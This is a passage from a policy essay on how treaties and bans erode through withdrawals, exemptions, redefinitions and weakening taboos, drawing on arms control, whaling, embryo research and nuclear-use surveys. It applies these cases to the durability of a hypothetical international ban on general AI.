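The Iran deal is the clearest case of a new government causing an exit. In 2015, under President Obama, the United States and five other powers agreed to relieve sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. President Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover missiles.

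Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% that weapons usually need. The United States had left the deal after one presidential election, and after the next, President Biden tried to restore it but couldn't bring Iran back to the old limits.

Technical change played a larger part in the end of the ABM Treaty. The treaty kept both sides from building extensive missile defences, so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. The Reagan administration tried to loosen the limits in 1985 by reinterpreting them. By 2001, supporters of missile defence could argue that interceptors were improving and that smaller hostile states might soon have long-range missiles. President George W. Bush had promised to build defences and gave notice of withdrawal 11 months after taking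 office. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a nuclear arms agreement that had not yet entered into force.

The INF Treaty shows how an accusation of cheating and a change of government can combine to end a treaty. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile, but it stayed in the treaty and tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. His government also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The change of president clearly mattered, but Russia had also started deploying its missile by then, so another president might eventually have left too.

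The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, but strong initial support didn't protect either one. Each lasted about 30 years before a president who had not helped negotiate it decided that it no longer served American interests.

A new government doesn't always reverse its predecessor's withdrawal from a treaty. As a candidate, Biden criticised the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but in 2021 his administration decided against rejoining because of Russia's violations, and Russia then left too.

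### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty under the same ruling family. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, after American officials accused it of running a secret enrichment programme, it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and that, by its count, only one day of the notice period was left.

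Other governments still had plenty of time to respond. North Korea didn't test a nuclear weapon until October 2006, 45 months after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States spent much of that time negotiating with it, but they disagreed about how much pressure to apply and failed to stop the test. A long response window wouldn't help an AI ban either if its members couldn't agree on how to respond.

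### New START ran out

A change of government can help a treaty survive, at least for a time. New START would have expired in February 2021, but Biden's administration agreed a five-year extension with Russia within two weeks of taking office. The treaty allowed only one extension, so it would still end in 2026 unless the two countries made a new agreement.

The treaty had stopped working properly before then. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, President Putin said he couldn't let Americans inspect nuclear sites while NATO countries openly wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Both governments said they still respected the limits on weapons.

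In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year, but Trump didn't take up the offer. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes him calling the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". He wanted a new agreement that included China, but China refused. By the American government's count, China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. *'No winners in nuclear war'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but they announced no replacement for New START.

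China's part in this shows a risk for an AI ban that begins with a few leading countries. A country outside the ban might be too far behind to matter when it is signed but become a serious rival 20 years later. The original members would then have a reason to leave, even if all of them had complied and none had changed governments.

### The landmine exits

No country left the Mine Ban Treaty during its first 26 years. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice within about eight weeks that they would withdraw. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

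Elections don't explain these exits. Social Democrats led the government in Lithuania, and conservatives led it in Finland. Lithuania's parliament voted to withdraw by 107 to 0 and Finland's by 157 to 18, so most opposition parties must have agreed too. Lithuania had already given notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs. Voters replaced the government a month later, and the new one let the exit go ahead. No other state had ever left that convention, which has 124 members according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

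In July 2026, Lithuanian politicians responded to Russia in the same way on a larger question. The parties in parliament agreed on a plan to lift the country's constitutional ban on nuclear weapons and foreign military bases, according to CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026). When all the main parties see the same threat, elections and a hard-to-amend constitution do little to protect a ban.

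The exits also came close together, which fits the earlier calculation about shared shocks. Five departures in roughly 3,900 years of combined membership amount to a risk of about 0.13% a year for each state. If members left independently at that rate, the chance of five or more leaving in a given year would be about three in a million. Anyone judging the treaty by its first 26 years would have missed the danger, because it came from a single event that affected several members at once.

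Ukraine also wanted to leave, but the exit clause didn't let it do so while it was at war. A Ukrainian member of parliament quoted in Defense News' *Kyiv plans exit from anti-landmine treaty as mines litter Ukraine* (2025) said, "We cannot remain bound by restrictions when the enemy faces none." In July 2025 the government announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this unlawful and says that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign behind the treaty, so it has a stake in a strict reading. Whether or not the suspension was lawful, the clause kept Ukraine formally in the treaty without stopping it from using mines.

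The states that left the mine ban convention have moved more slowly. *Литва офіційно вийшла з конвенції про заборону протипіхотних мін* (2025) reports that Lithuania's exit took effect on 27 December 2025, six months after its notice, and that its defence ministry planned to begin talks about buying or producing mines only then. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland wants to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, about two years after it left. A state leaving an AI ban might not need as much time, since it would already have data centres for permitted tools.

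A government may join a disarmament treaty even when it faces a security threat. Lebanon had for years cited its security situation as an obstacle to joining the Mine Ban Treaty, but it joined in May 2026, in the middle of a conflict (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). With the Marshall Islands and Tonga also joining, the treaty still had 162 members in November.

The landmine treaty can survive five departures because Peru can safely go without mines even if Poland has them. An AI ban would be less able to survive a few exits, but its members would also have a stronger reason to prevent them.

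### Treaties that outlived many governments

No member has left the Antarctic Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since 1961, and the White House has changed party nine times since then. Britain and Argentina stayed in the treaty while they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982. Russia took over the Soviet Union's membership when the Soviet Union broke up.

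These treaties required governments to give up things they didn't want very much. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty banning them, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Antarctica had no permanent population and no mines or oil wells for a ban to close. The ABM Treaty is a closer precedent for a ban on something governments see as a growing source of power.

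A treaty can also fail while its members stay in it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for almost two decades after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and inspectors found that Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. Neither government had any reason to leave, because it could cheat and keep its reputation as a member. Similar cheating would be a disaster for an AI ban, even if no state left.

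### How often new governments leave

The United States joined eight of the nine agreements in the first table, and the Iran deal brings its total to nine. While these agreements were in force, there were 44 changes of party in the White House, counting each change once for every agreement it affected. The United States left four of the nine agreements after such a change, so withdrawal followed about 9% of the 44 changes. The White House has changed party about once every seven years since 1961, so this comes to roughly 1.3% a year for each agreement.

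That figure is rough and probably too high, because the sample contains the most famous exits. Some of these exits might also have happened without a new party in power, and the party in power will have changed at some point before any decades-old treaty ends. But in all four cases the previous president had kept the agreement, which makes the case for blaming new governments stronger than the count alone suggests.

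Democracies look more reliable in studies that cover more countries. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 1989. They tested whether countries were more likely to abandon an alliance after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader. Such changes made non-democracies more likely to abandon alliances but had no detectable effect in democracies.

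Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* that new leaders may want new policies if they answer to different supporters. But democratic leaders have less reason to change course because they have to appeal to a broad public, and less opportunity because they share power with legislatures and courts. In an interview, Mattes (2023) extended the argument to the United States and said that democracies' foreign policies are more stable than people generally assume.

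The American exits don't necessarily contradict the study's finding. The study covered alliances, which often have bases, joint plans and many supporters in both parties, whereas an arms treaty may have few defenders outside the foreign ministry. American presidents can also withdraw from treaties on their own, so the legislature that is supposed to slow them down often has no say. An AI ban would probably fall somewhere between an alliance and an arms treaty, with companies lobbying on both sides.

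States rarely leave treaties. Between 1945 and 2010, they ratified 2,579 multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left only 572 times. If the average membership had lasted 20 years, the yearly risk of a state leaving a given treaty would be about 0.04%. A broader count of 1,547 departures by 2004 would bring that risk closer to 0.1%. An AI ban would require more of states than most of these treaties do, so the risk of a state leaving it would probably be higher.

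Research on international organisations also suggests that elections are not the main reason states leave. Among 493 organisations with about 200 withdrawals since 1945, states were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members, or when other members had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a longer record of 488 exits since 1914 and finds that governments often leave to force a change in the organisation and later return.

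That pattern would be riskier under an AI ban, because rivals unsure of the departing government's plans might prepare for a race during the negotiations.

### A ban that depends on two or three powers

Suppose each major power in a ban has a 0.2% chance each year of leaving for reasons unrelated to domestic politics, such as a new threat or an accusation of cheating. Suppose also that its government changes every seven years, or about 14 times a century, and that each change brings an extra chance of leaving. If the powers act independently, the chance that all of them stay for a century is as follows.

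| Extra chance of leaving at each change | Average yearly risk per power | One power | Two powers | Three powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 71% | 51% | 36% |
| 5% | 0.9% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 9% | 1.5% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The extra chance is invented in every row except the last, which uses the rough American figure. A ban would have an even chance of keeping two such powers for a century only if no more than about one change of government in 100 led to an exit. Both main parties in each country would have to support the ban almost all the time.

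The results on alliances suggest that a change of leadership in China could threaten the treaty more than one in the United States if the new leaders have different supporters. China may therefore not be the safer partner, even though it has no competitive elections. Two such changes in a century, each with a 30% chance of ending China's membership, would be about as dangerous as 14 American changes of party, each with a 5% chance of ending US membership. The changes in China would also be harder to predict.

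The loss of one power would hurt a small ban more than a large one. The ABM and INF treaties ended as soon as the United States left, since each restrained only two sides. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that international organisations usually survive withdrawals, but that the departure of a founding member can hasten their end. Exits by economically powerful states, however, seemed to help organisations survive, often because the other members agreed to reforms or the state returned. The United States and China would be both founders and economic powers in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, so the departure of either could hasten the agreement's end or help it survive. For it to survive, there would need to be enough time to negotiate before either country could build general AI.

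New governments can also put many agreements in doubt at once. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) note in *Exit from International Organizations*. If an AI ban depended on separate agreements about chip exports, inspections and sanctions, one new president could weaken all of them in his or her first months.

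An approaching election could weaken a ban before anyone voted. Suppose an American candidate who opposes the ban has a 40% chance of winning and, if elected, a 50% chance of building general AI. The Chinese government would then face a 20% chance that the United States would build it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a 20% chance of a rival building superintelligence was enough to make a government build it first, if that government saw only a 10% chance of losing control.

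## How exemptions and new definitions loosen long-lived bans

A government that has tired of a ban can remain a member and change what the ban prohibits in practice, by granting exemptions or reinterpreting the text. Unlike a withdrawal, these gradual changes often have no specific date and give other members no reason to object.

### How a boundary moves

Boundary creep can happen in four steps, though few real cases follow all of them exactly.

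1. Drafters leave the boundary vague, or draw it around the technology of their own time.
2. Somebody asks for an exception that is hard to refuse, usually for health, science or defence.
3. People come to depend on the exception. They build careers and buy equipment on the assumption that it will continue.
4. Officials adopt a new definition that covers what people are already doing, and the next request starts from there.

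Suppose a ban on general AI permits only medical systems that do a single task. In year 5, regulators let hospitals connect a system that diagnoses patients to one that plans their treatment, because patients do better when the two are connected. In year 12, they let the combined system design drug trials under a doctor's supervision. By year 20, it also writes its own software and hires contractors, and regulators redefine "medical system" to include it because most large hospitals already use it this way.

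Each decision looked reasonable because officials compared the request with what was already legal and found the difference small. Nobody compared what was legal in year 20 with what had been legal in year 0. Over those 20 years, a single-task tool became a broad, capable and fairly independent system, which is what the drafters had meant to prohibit.

Fear of blame might stop officials from going this far. The ethics boards that refuse human challenge trials show that regulators can stay cautious for decades. But if an exception lasted ten years without an accident, the next one would be easier to defend.

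### Scientific whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, and its moratorium took effect in 1986. An exemption already in the whaling convention of 1946 loosened the ban. According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the convention lets any member government permit its own citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it thinks fit. The convention doesn't define scientific research, and it allows the sale of the meat.

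Before the moratorium, governments rarely used this exemption on a large scale. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, a briefing from a conservation group that opposes commercial whaling, counts 840 whales that Japan killed under such permits in the preceding 31 years, or about 27 a year. Over roughly the next two decades, Japan killed 8,715 minke whales in the Antarctic alone, or about 400 a year. The Commission's own records, *Total catches since 1986*, give nearly the same Antarctic total.

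| Season | Whales killed under Japan's Antarctic permits | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 | 273 | First season of the research programme |
| 1995/96 | 440 | Japan raises its yearly target from about 300 to 400 |
| 2005/06 | 866 | A new programme doubles the target and adds two species |
| 2012/13 | 103 | Japan keeps the target of 850 minke whales but falls far short |
| 2014/15 | 0 | First season after the Court's ruling |
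| 2015/16 | 335 | Japan starts again on a smaller scale |
| 2018/19 | 334 | Last season before Japan leaves |

One stated purpose of the programme, under which Japan killed whales, was to provide a scientific basis for settling the dispute over whether the whaling moratorium was necessary.

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over its second Antarctic whaling programme, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four. The judges declined to define scientific research and accepted that it could involve killing whales. But they held that a government's own opinion couldn't settle whether a programme qualified for the research exemption, so they asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims. Japan had shown no sign of studying whether non-lethal methods would work, had launched the second programme before the final review of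 the first, and had set no end date. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales and could point to only two peer-reviewed papers.

The ruling stopped the Antarctic hunt for one season. Payne noted in *Australia v. Japan* (2014) that the ruling didn't affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future permits. The Commission later declared that governments would need its approval for research whaling, but it had no power to enforce this, according to The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits*.

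Japan left the Commission in June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling openly. *Japan to resume commercial whaling, but not in Antarctic* (Yamaguchi, 2018) reports that the government considered whale stocks healthy enough to hunt and thought conservationists dominated the Commission. Japan gave up Antarctic whaling at the same time because, its officials said, non-members weren't allowed to hunt there.

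The research exemption had allowed more whaling than the exit did. Japan killed 640 whales under its research permits in 2018 and the following Antarctic season. For 2026, it authorised a commercial catch of up to 412, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). Falling demand helps explain the decline. Japanese people ate around 200,000 tons of whale meat a year in the 1960s and now eat roughly 5,000.

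Even so, the moratorium greatly reduced whaling. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the 20th century, or about 30,000 a year. From 1985/86 to 2018/19, the recorded total was 56,809, or about 1,700 a year, including hunting by indigenous peoples. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because whalers had already destroyed many populations. But whales can recover while a few countries kill several hundred a year, whereas a single licence to build general AI could undo a worldwide ban.

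The moratorium has also survived attempts to end it. At the Commission's meeting in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day.

### A definition from 1972

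The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying space-based missile defences, but its definition of these defences described the technology of 1972. After President Reagan announced a missile defence research programme in 1983, his officials argued that lasers and other new technologies fell outside part of the ban.

The national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, disclosed this "broad interpretation" in a television interview on 6 October 1985. It would let the United States develop and test space-based lasers but not deploy them. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that a government lawyer told Congress the treaty's wording was "ambiguous". *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper in favour of missile defence, supported the broad reading on practical grounds, arguing that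 research had gone faster than expected and that the narrow reading now kept scientists from building on it.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* (1986), Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, quickly complained that the new reading would gut it, and many of America's European allies also opposed it. Within days, Reagan decided that the broad reading was legally justified but that his programme would follow the narrow one. Secretary of State George Shultz said that the narrow reading allowed all the tests the government had planned, so the decision did little to restrict the programme at first.

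According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Clinton administration declared the narrow reading correct in July 1993. The broad reading had been the official American view for almost eight years, but the programme had not been run under it. Allies and the treaty's negotiator could therefore challenge it before the work of scientists and companies came to depend on it.

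The same treaty then came under pressure over which missile defences it banned. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, but as those defences improved, they began to resemble the forbidden kind. In 1994 Russia proposed limiting interceptors to 3 kilometres a second. The United States wanted limits of 3 for those on land, 4.5 for those at sea and 5.5 for those launched from aircraft. The two countries signed agreements on the dividing line in 1997, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The process was slow, but the new line needed both sides' agreement. The United States still left the treaty in 2002, despite the restored reading and the new line.

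### The 14-day limit

Many countries forbid scientists to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge gives several reasons for this limit in his presentation *The 14-day rule* (2022). The nervous system hasn't started to form by then, and a simple number is easy for everybody to understand and apply. The limit was also easy to accept, because nobody at the time could keep an embryo alive for more than seven days.

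Britain put the limit on lab-grown human embryos into law in 1990, and for the next 26 years it didn't stop any experiments. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for up to 13 days, then ended their work to comply. On 26 May 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the limit in its guidelines, as Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body* reported, and allowed longer experiments under special oversight.

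Some of the researchers behind the 2016 work belonged to the group that revised the guidelines, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Critics writing for the Royal Society of Canada objected that the revision dropped the limit before the public was consulted, when people might have wanted a shorter one. They also feared that countries without their own laws would attract controversial research.

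Lovell-Badge, who chaired the revision, told The Independent that his group had relaxed the rules but hadn't abandoned them. Live Science's *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos* reports that another member, Kathy Niakan, said longer experiments would still be illegal in many places. A committee of experts was able to change the professional guidelines, but scientists in Britain would still need a legislature to change the law before they could run longer experiments.

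Scientists' early obedience to this limit proved very little, because they couldn't have broken it. A ban on general AI could look just as secure while nobody knew how to build the banned systems. The pressure on the ban would begin when somebody came close to being able to build them, and the people best qualified to advise on it might be the ones who wanted to do the building.

### The American pause on gain-of-function research

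In October 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Such "gain-of-function" experiments can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident with an altered virus could start one. Agencies could exempt work they considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten resume.

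The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. The new rules covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" but excluded work to monitor natural viruses or develop vaccines. Both exclusions had obvious public benefits, but they depended on a project's purpose. A virus altered for vaccine research can be as dangerous as the same virus altered for another reason. Over the next several years, officials sent only a handful of projects to the review panel.

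After the COVID-19 pandemic, the government tightened the rules again. In 2023 its biosecurity advisers recommended removing the two exclusions. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and another replacement of the rules. The pandemic had given politicians a reason to tighten them, whether or not laboratory research had caused it. Supporters of an AI ban can't rely on a similar warning, because the disaster they fear might leave nobody able to tighten the ban.

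### The words an AI ban would depend on

"General" may be the hardest word to define consistently over time, because no particular number of tasks separates a narrow system from a general one. Scher and colleagues would explicitly exempt safe, application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. But running a hospital or a company could also count as an application, and it would require most of the abilities the ban was supposed to restrict.

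The meaning of "autonomous" depends on what counts as human control. A person could approve every action, approve a summary of a thousand actions, or check a small sample afterwards. A regulation that requires "human oversight" might accept any of these. Companies that compete on speed would have reason to push for the loosest interpretation.

Whether an AI system counts as "superintelligent" depends on which people it is compared with. If officials compare it with experts who use permitted tools, every improvement in those tools raises the threshold. A system could then outperform every unaided human without counting as superintelligent.

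Somebody has to decide which computation counts towards a "training run", even though having a numerical limit makes the term seem more exact. Suppose a developer trains ten specialised models with 9 × 10²³ FLOP each, just under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴, and then merges them. No single run exceeds the ceiling, but the combined system has used nine times the permitted computation. A developer could also take a model that is already above the ceiling and train it a little more each year.

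Scher and colleagues recognise the danger from methods that get more out of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They propose that inspectors check that medium-sized runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list. This would block some ways round the ceiling, but officials could then loosen the ban by adding methods to the list.

A compute limit also becomes outdated as methods improve, even if nobody changes it. Suppose officials raise the limit by 10% a year to help ordinary businesses, and restrictions on research slow improvements in methods to another 10% a year. Each change looks trivial, but after 25 years developers could legally train models that would have required about 117 times the original limit using the original methods.

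Officials could offset better methods by lowering the limit. The draft treaty allows changes to its limits after it takes effect, and Scher and colleagues want these changes to need the agreement of only a few governments, so that the council can respond quickly. The same arrangement would let the United States and China loosen the limits quickly if both came to want more powerful models.

### Exceptions that could widen

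In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, even Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the strongest supporters of a ban, favour exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". They also expect better verification to let governments permit more kinds of AI. That would be a good reason to widen an exception, but a government could claim that verification had improved when it hadn't.

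An exception for defence would be the most similar to the whaling permits, because the government that wanted the system would decide whether it needed one. It could keep its evidence secret, and it might argue that it had to build a forbidden system to learn how to defend against one. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem. It lets members keep dangerous agents for protective purposes, and outsiders can't always tell whether a laboratory is working on defence or attack.

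Safety research would be the hardest exception for a ban's supporters to refuse. A conditional ban can end only when scientists know how to build general AI safely, and some of them will say that they need powerful systems to find out. Like Japan's whalers, they would be doing what the ban restricts partly to learn whether the restriction was still necessary. They might well be right that they need such systems, since researchers can't be sure that what they learn from weak systems will hold for strong ones.

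The Court's test for whaling would be useful here. A licence for safety research could state the question and why a smaller system couldn't answer it, set an end date and require published results. But the Court ruled more than 26 years after Japan's first research season began. Somebody would have to apply the test to an AI project before training began.

### Commitments that have already changed

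Nobody has tested these exceptions, because no ban on general AI exists. However, companies and governments have already loosened some weaker commitments on AI.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it follows when developing more powerful models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

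There is a reasonable argument for that condition, because a company that stopped alone could fall behind less cautious rivals. Anthropic has also said it would pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. But the condition excuses the company from pausing when the race is closest, which is also when it would be most tempted to take risks. Anthropic could revise its own pledge without anyone else's consent, so the change is better evidence about voluntary promises than about laws.

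The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. An amending law came into force six days before the deadline and postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

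The delay may turn out to be harmless, since enforcing rules that nobody knows how to follow could discredit the whole law. The amendment also tightened the law by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. But companies now have more time to build businesses around uses that the duties would restrict, which gives them more reason to ask for another delay. A second delay would be much harder to defend once the standards are ready.

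### When a looser boundary helps

Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easy to amend, which suggests that a ban nobody can adjust may break. Without the whaling convention's research exemption, Japan might have kept its objection to the moratorium or left the Commission in the 1980s. The exemption may have kept Japan in the Commission for three decades, during which other countries could sue it and scientists could review its programme.

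The exemption may also have prolonged Antarctic whaling. Japan stopped hunting there only when it left the International Whaling Commission, and the permits had let it keep its fleet and crews working while demand for the meat collapsed. Nobody can tell which effect was larger without knowing what Japan would have done in 1987 without the exemption.

Restrictions can also tighten. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to halve the missile defences their treaty allowed, from two sites each to one. Iceland, which resumed commercial whaling in 2006, plans to introduce a bill for a permanent ban in February 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). Tightening seems easiest when the forbidden activity is no longer profitable. Most of Iceland's whale meat now goes to tourists, and the country has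 one whaling company left. General AI would probably become more valuable over time, so a ban on it is less likely to tighten.

### Telling adaptation from erosion

An exemption deserves more suspicion if the people who grant it also expect to profit from it. Japan issued its own whaling permits, whereas Russia and the United States had to agree on the speed limits for interceptors.

Regulators can still refuse a new use if they examine it before anyone depends on it. Once a thousand hospitals rely on it, regulators are mostly left to decide how to classify it. An exemption that expires unless renewed gives them another chance to refuse, though Japan's yearly permits show that renewal can become routine.

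Officials who are adapting a ban to new technology should sometimes tighten it, because some discoveries will make permitted systems more dangerous than expected. If 30 decisions in a row loosen the rules, that pattern matters more than the reasons given for each decision, and it suggests that officials are weakening the ban rather than adapting it.

The most direct way to check whether a ban has eroded is to measure its breakout time, meaning how long it would take someone to build general AI starting from the permitted systems. Suppose the ban originally kept every country at least 24 months away. If a new exemption for medical AI left that time unchanged, the exemption would be an adaptation, even if it altered much of the text. If a series of exemptions cut the time to 15 months, the ban would have eroded. It would also have eroded if better methods had cut the time without any change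 to the rules.

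## Whether taboos outlast the generation that made them

Heninger argued that supporters of a long ban have to win over each generation in turn. If people came to find building general AI repugnant, a ban would need fewer inspectors, and officials would be less willing to grant exemptions that weaken it.

A taboo is a rule that people keep because breaking it seems wrong or even unthinkable. It should hold even when people think they can escape punishment, whereas a rule kept only from fear of punishment fails. It is hard to tell from outside which motive is restraining a government, because a government that holds back usually has both.

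In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald describes a taboo on using nuclear weapons of any size, which rests on widespread revulsion. Some American officials once considered small nuclear weapons a plausible choice in a limited war, but she thinks that option has become practically unthinkable. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why governments have not used nuclear and chemical weapons more. The United States, for example, didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its enemies had none, though the Soviet Union, which supported those enemies, did.

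### Eighty years without nuclear war

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In an interview with SGI Quarterly, Tannenwald attributed this to a worldwide protest movement, antinuclear politics at the United Nations, the risk of escalation and the consciences of individual leaders. Avoiding escalation is ordinary prudence, so the eighty years of non-use aren't all evidence of a taboo.

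Survey experiments try to isolate the nuclear taboo by describing a situation in which breaking it would be useful. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. The paper concluded that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mostly by their military usefulness.

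Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, which might kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% still preferred it if it would kill two million, according to Scientific American. About 59% would approve in either case if the president ordered the strike.

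Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that an even larger share of respondents would approve of a conventional attack designed to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians than of a nuclear one. So respondents were willing to support killing civilians by either means, and the nuclear taboo added little restraint.

Later studies are somewhat more reassuring. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used the same scenario with 2,957 Americans in 2024 and varied how many soldiers the bomb would save.

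| American soldiers at risk | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 | Prefer a strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Overall, about 70% of the choices were to continue the ground war. Fewer people chose the larger strike than in the 2015 experiment, even though twice as many soldiers were at risk. This doesn't prove the taboo had grown stronger, because the newer sample came from a paid online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

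The newer study also found that the aversion varies widely between people. Among those who scored highest on support for harsh treatment of others, such as the death penalty, more than 40% preferred a nuclear strike that would save only 100 soldiers. A taboo that most people hold may therefore restrain a typical leader but not an unusual one, and a ban on general AI might have to survive fifty or a hundred leaders in the countries that matter.

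People also became more willing to use the bomb when they could compare it with something worse. Among those first offered only the strike that would kill two million, 27.6% chose it. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, 40% chose one of the two. A similar comparison could weaken a taboo on general AI. A human-level system may look moderate to a government that is considering building superintelligence, although the ban prohibits both.

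### What people say when nothing is at stake

Americans sound much firmer in opposing nuclear use when a question involves no trade-off, such as the lives of 20,000 soldiers. In a survey reported by UMass Amherst, 83% said that launching another nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, quoted in *The Nuclear Taboo*, notes that the share of Americans who consider nuclear use a violation of international law has also held steady at 83% since 2017.

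In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question from the 2017 study with variations. They found that Americans strongly believe targeting civilians is wrong. They expect that a majority would oppose such an attack in real life. Carpenter adds that people are less willing to support nuclear strikes when told about international law or reminded what the weapons do. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that the survey literature rests on theoretical mistakes that limit what it can reveal about the future of nuclear restraint.

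The experiments are also limited as evidence about governments, because a respondent who chooses a strike in an online survey doesn't have to face allies, generals or the aftermath. The eighty years of real restraint, which include several wars in which a president could have used the bomb, are better evidence of whether leaders will hold back. But the surveys still give reason to doubt that a large majority for an AI ban proves there is a taboo, since it is easier to support a ban in the abstract than in a specific case.

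### Young people and the bomb

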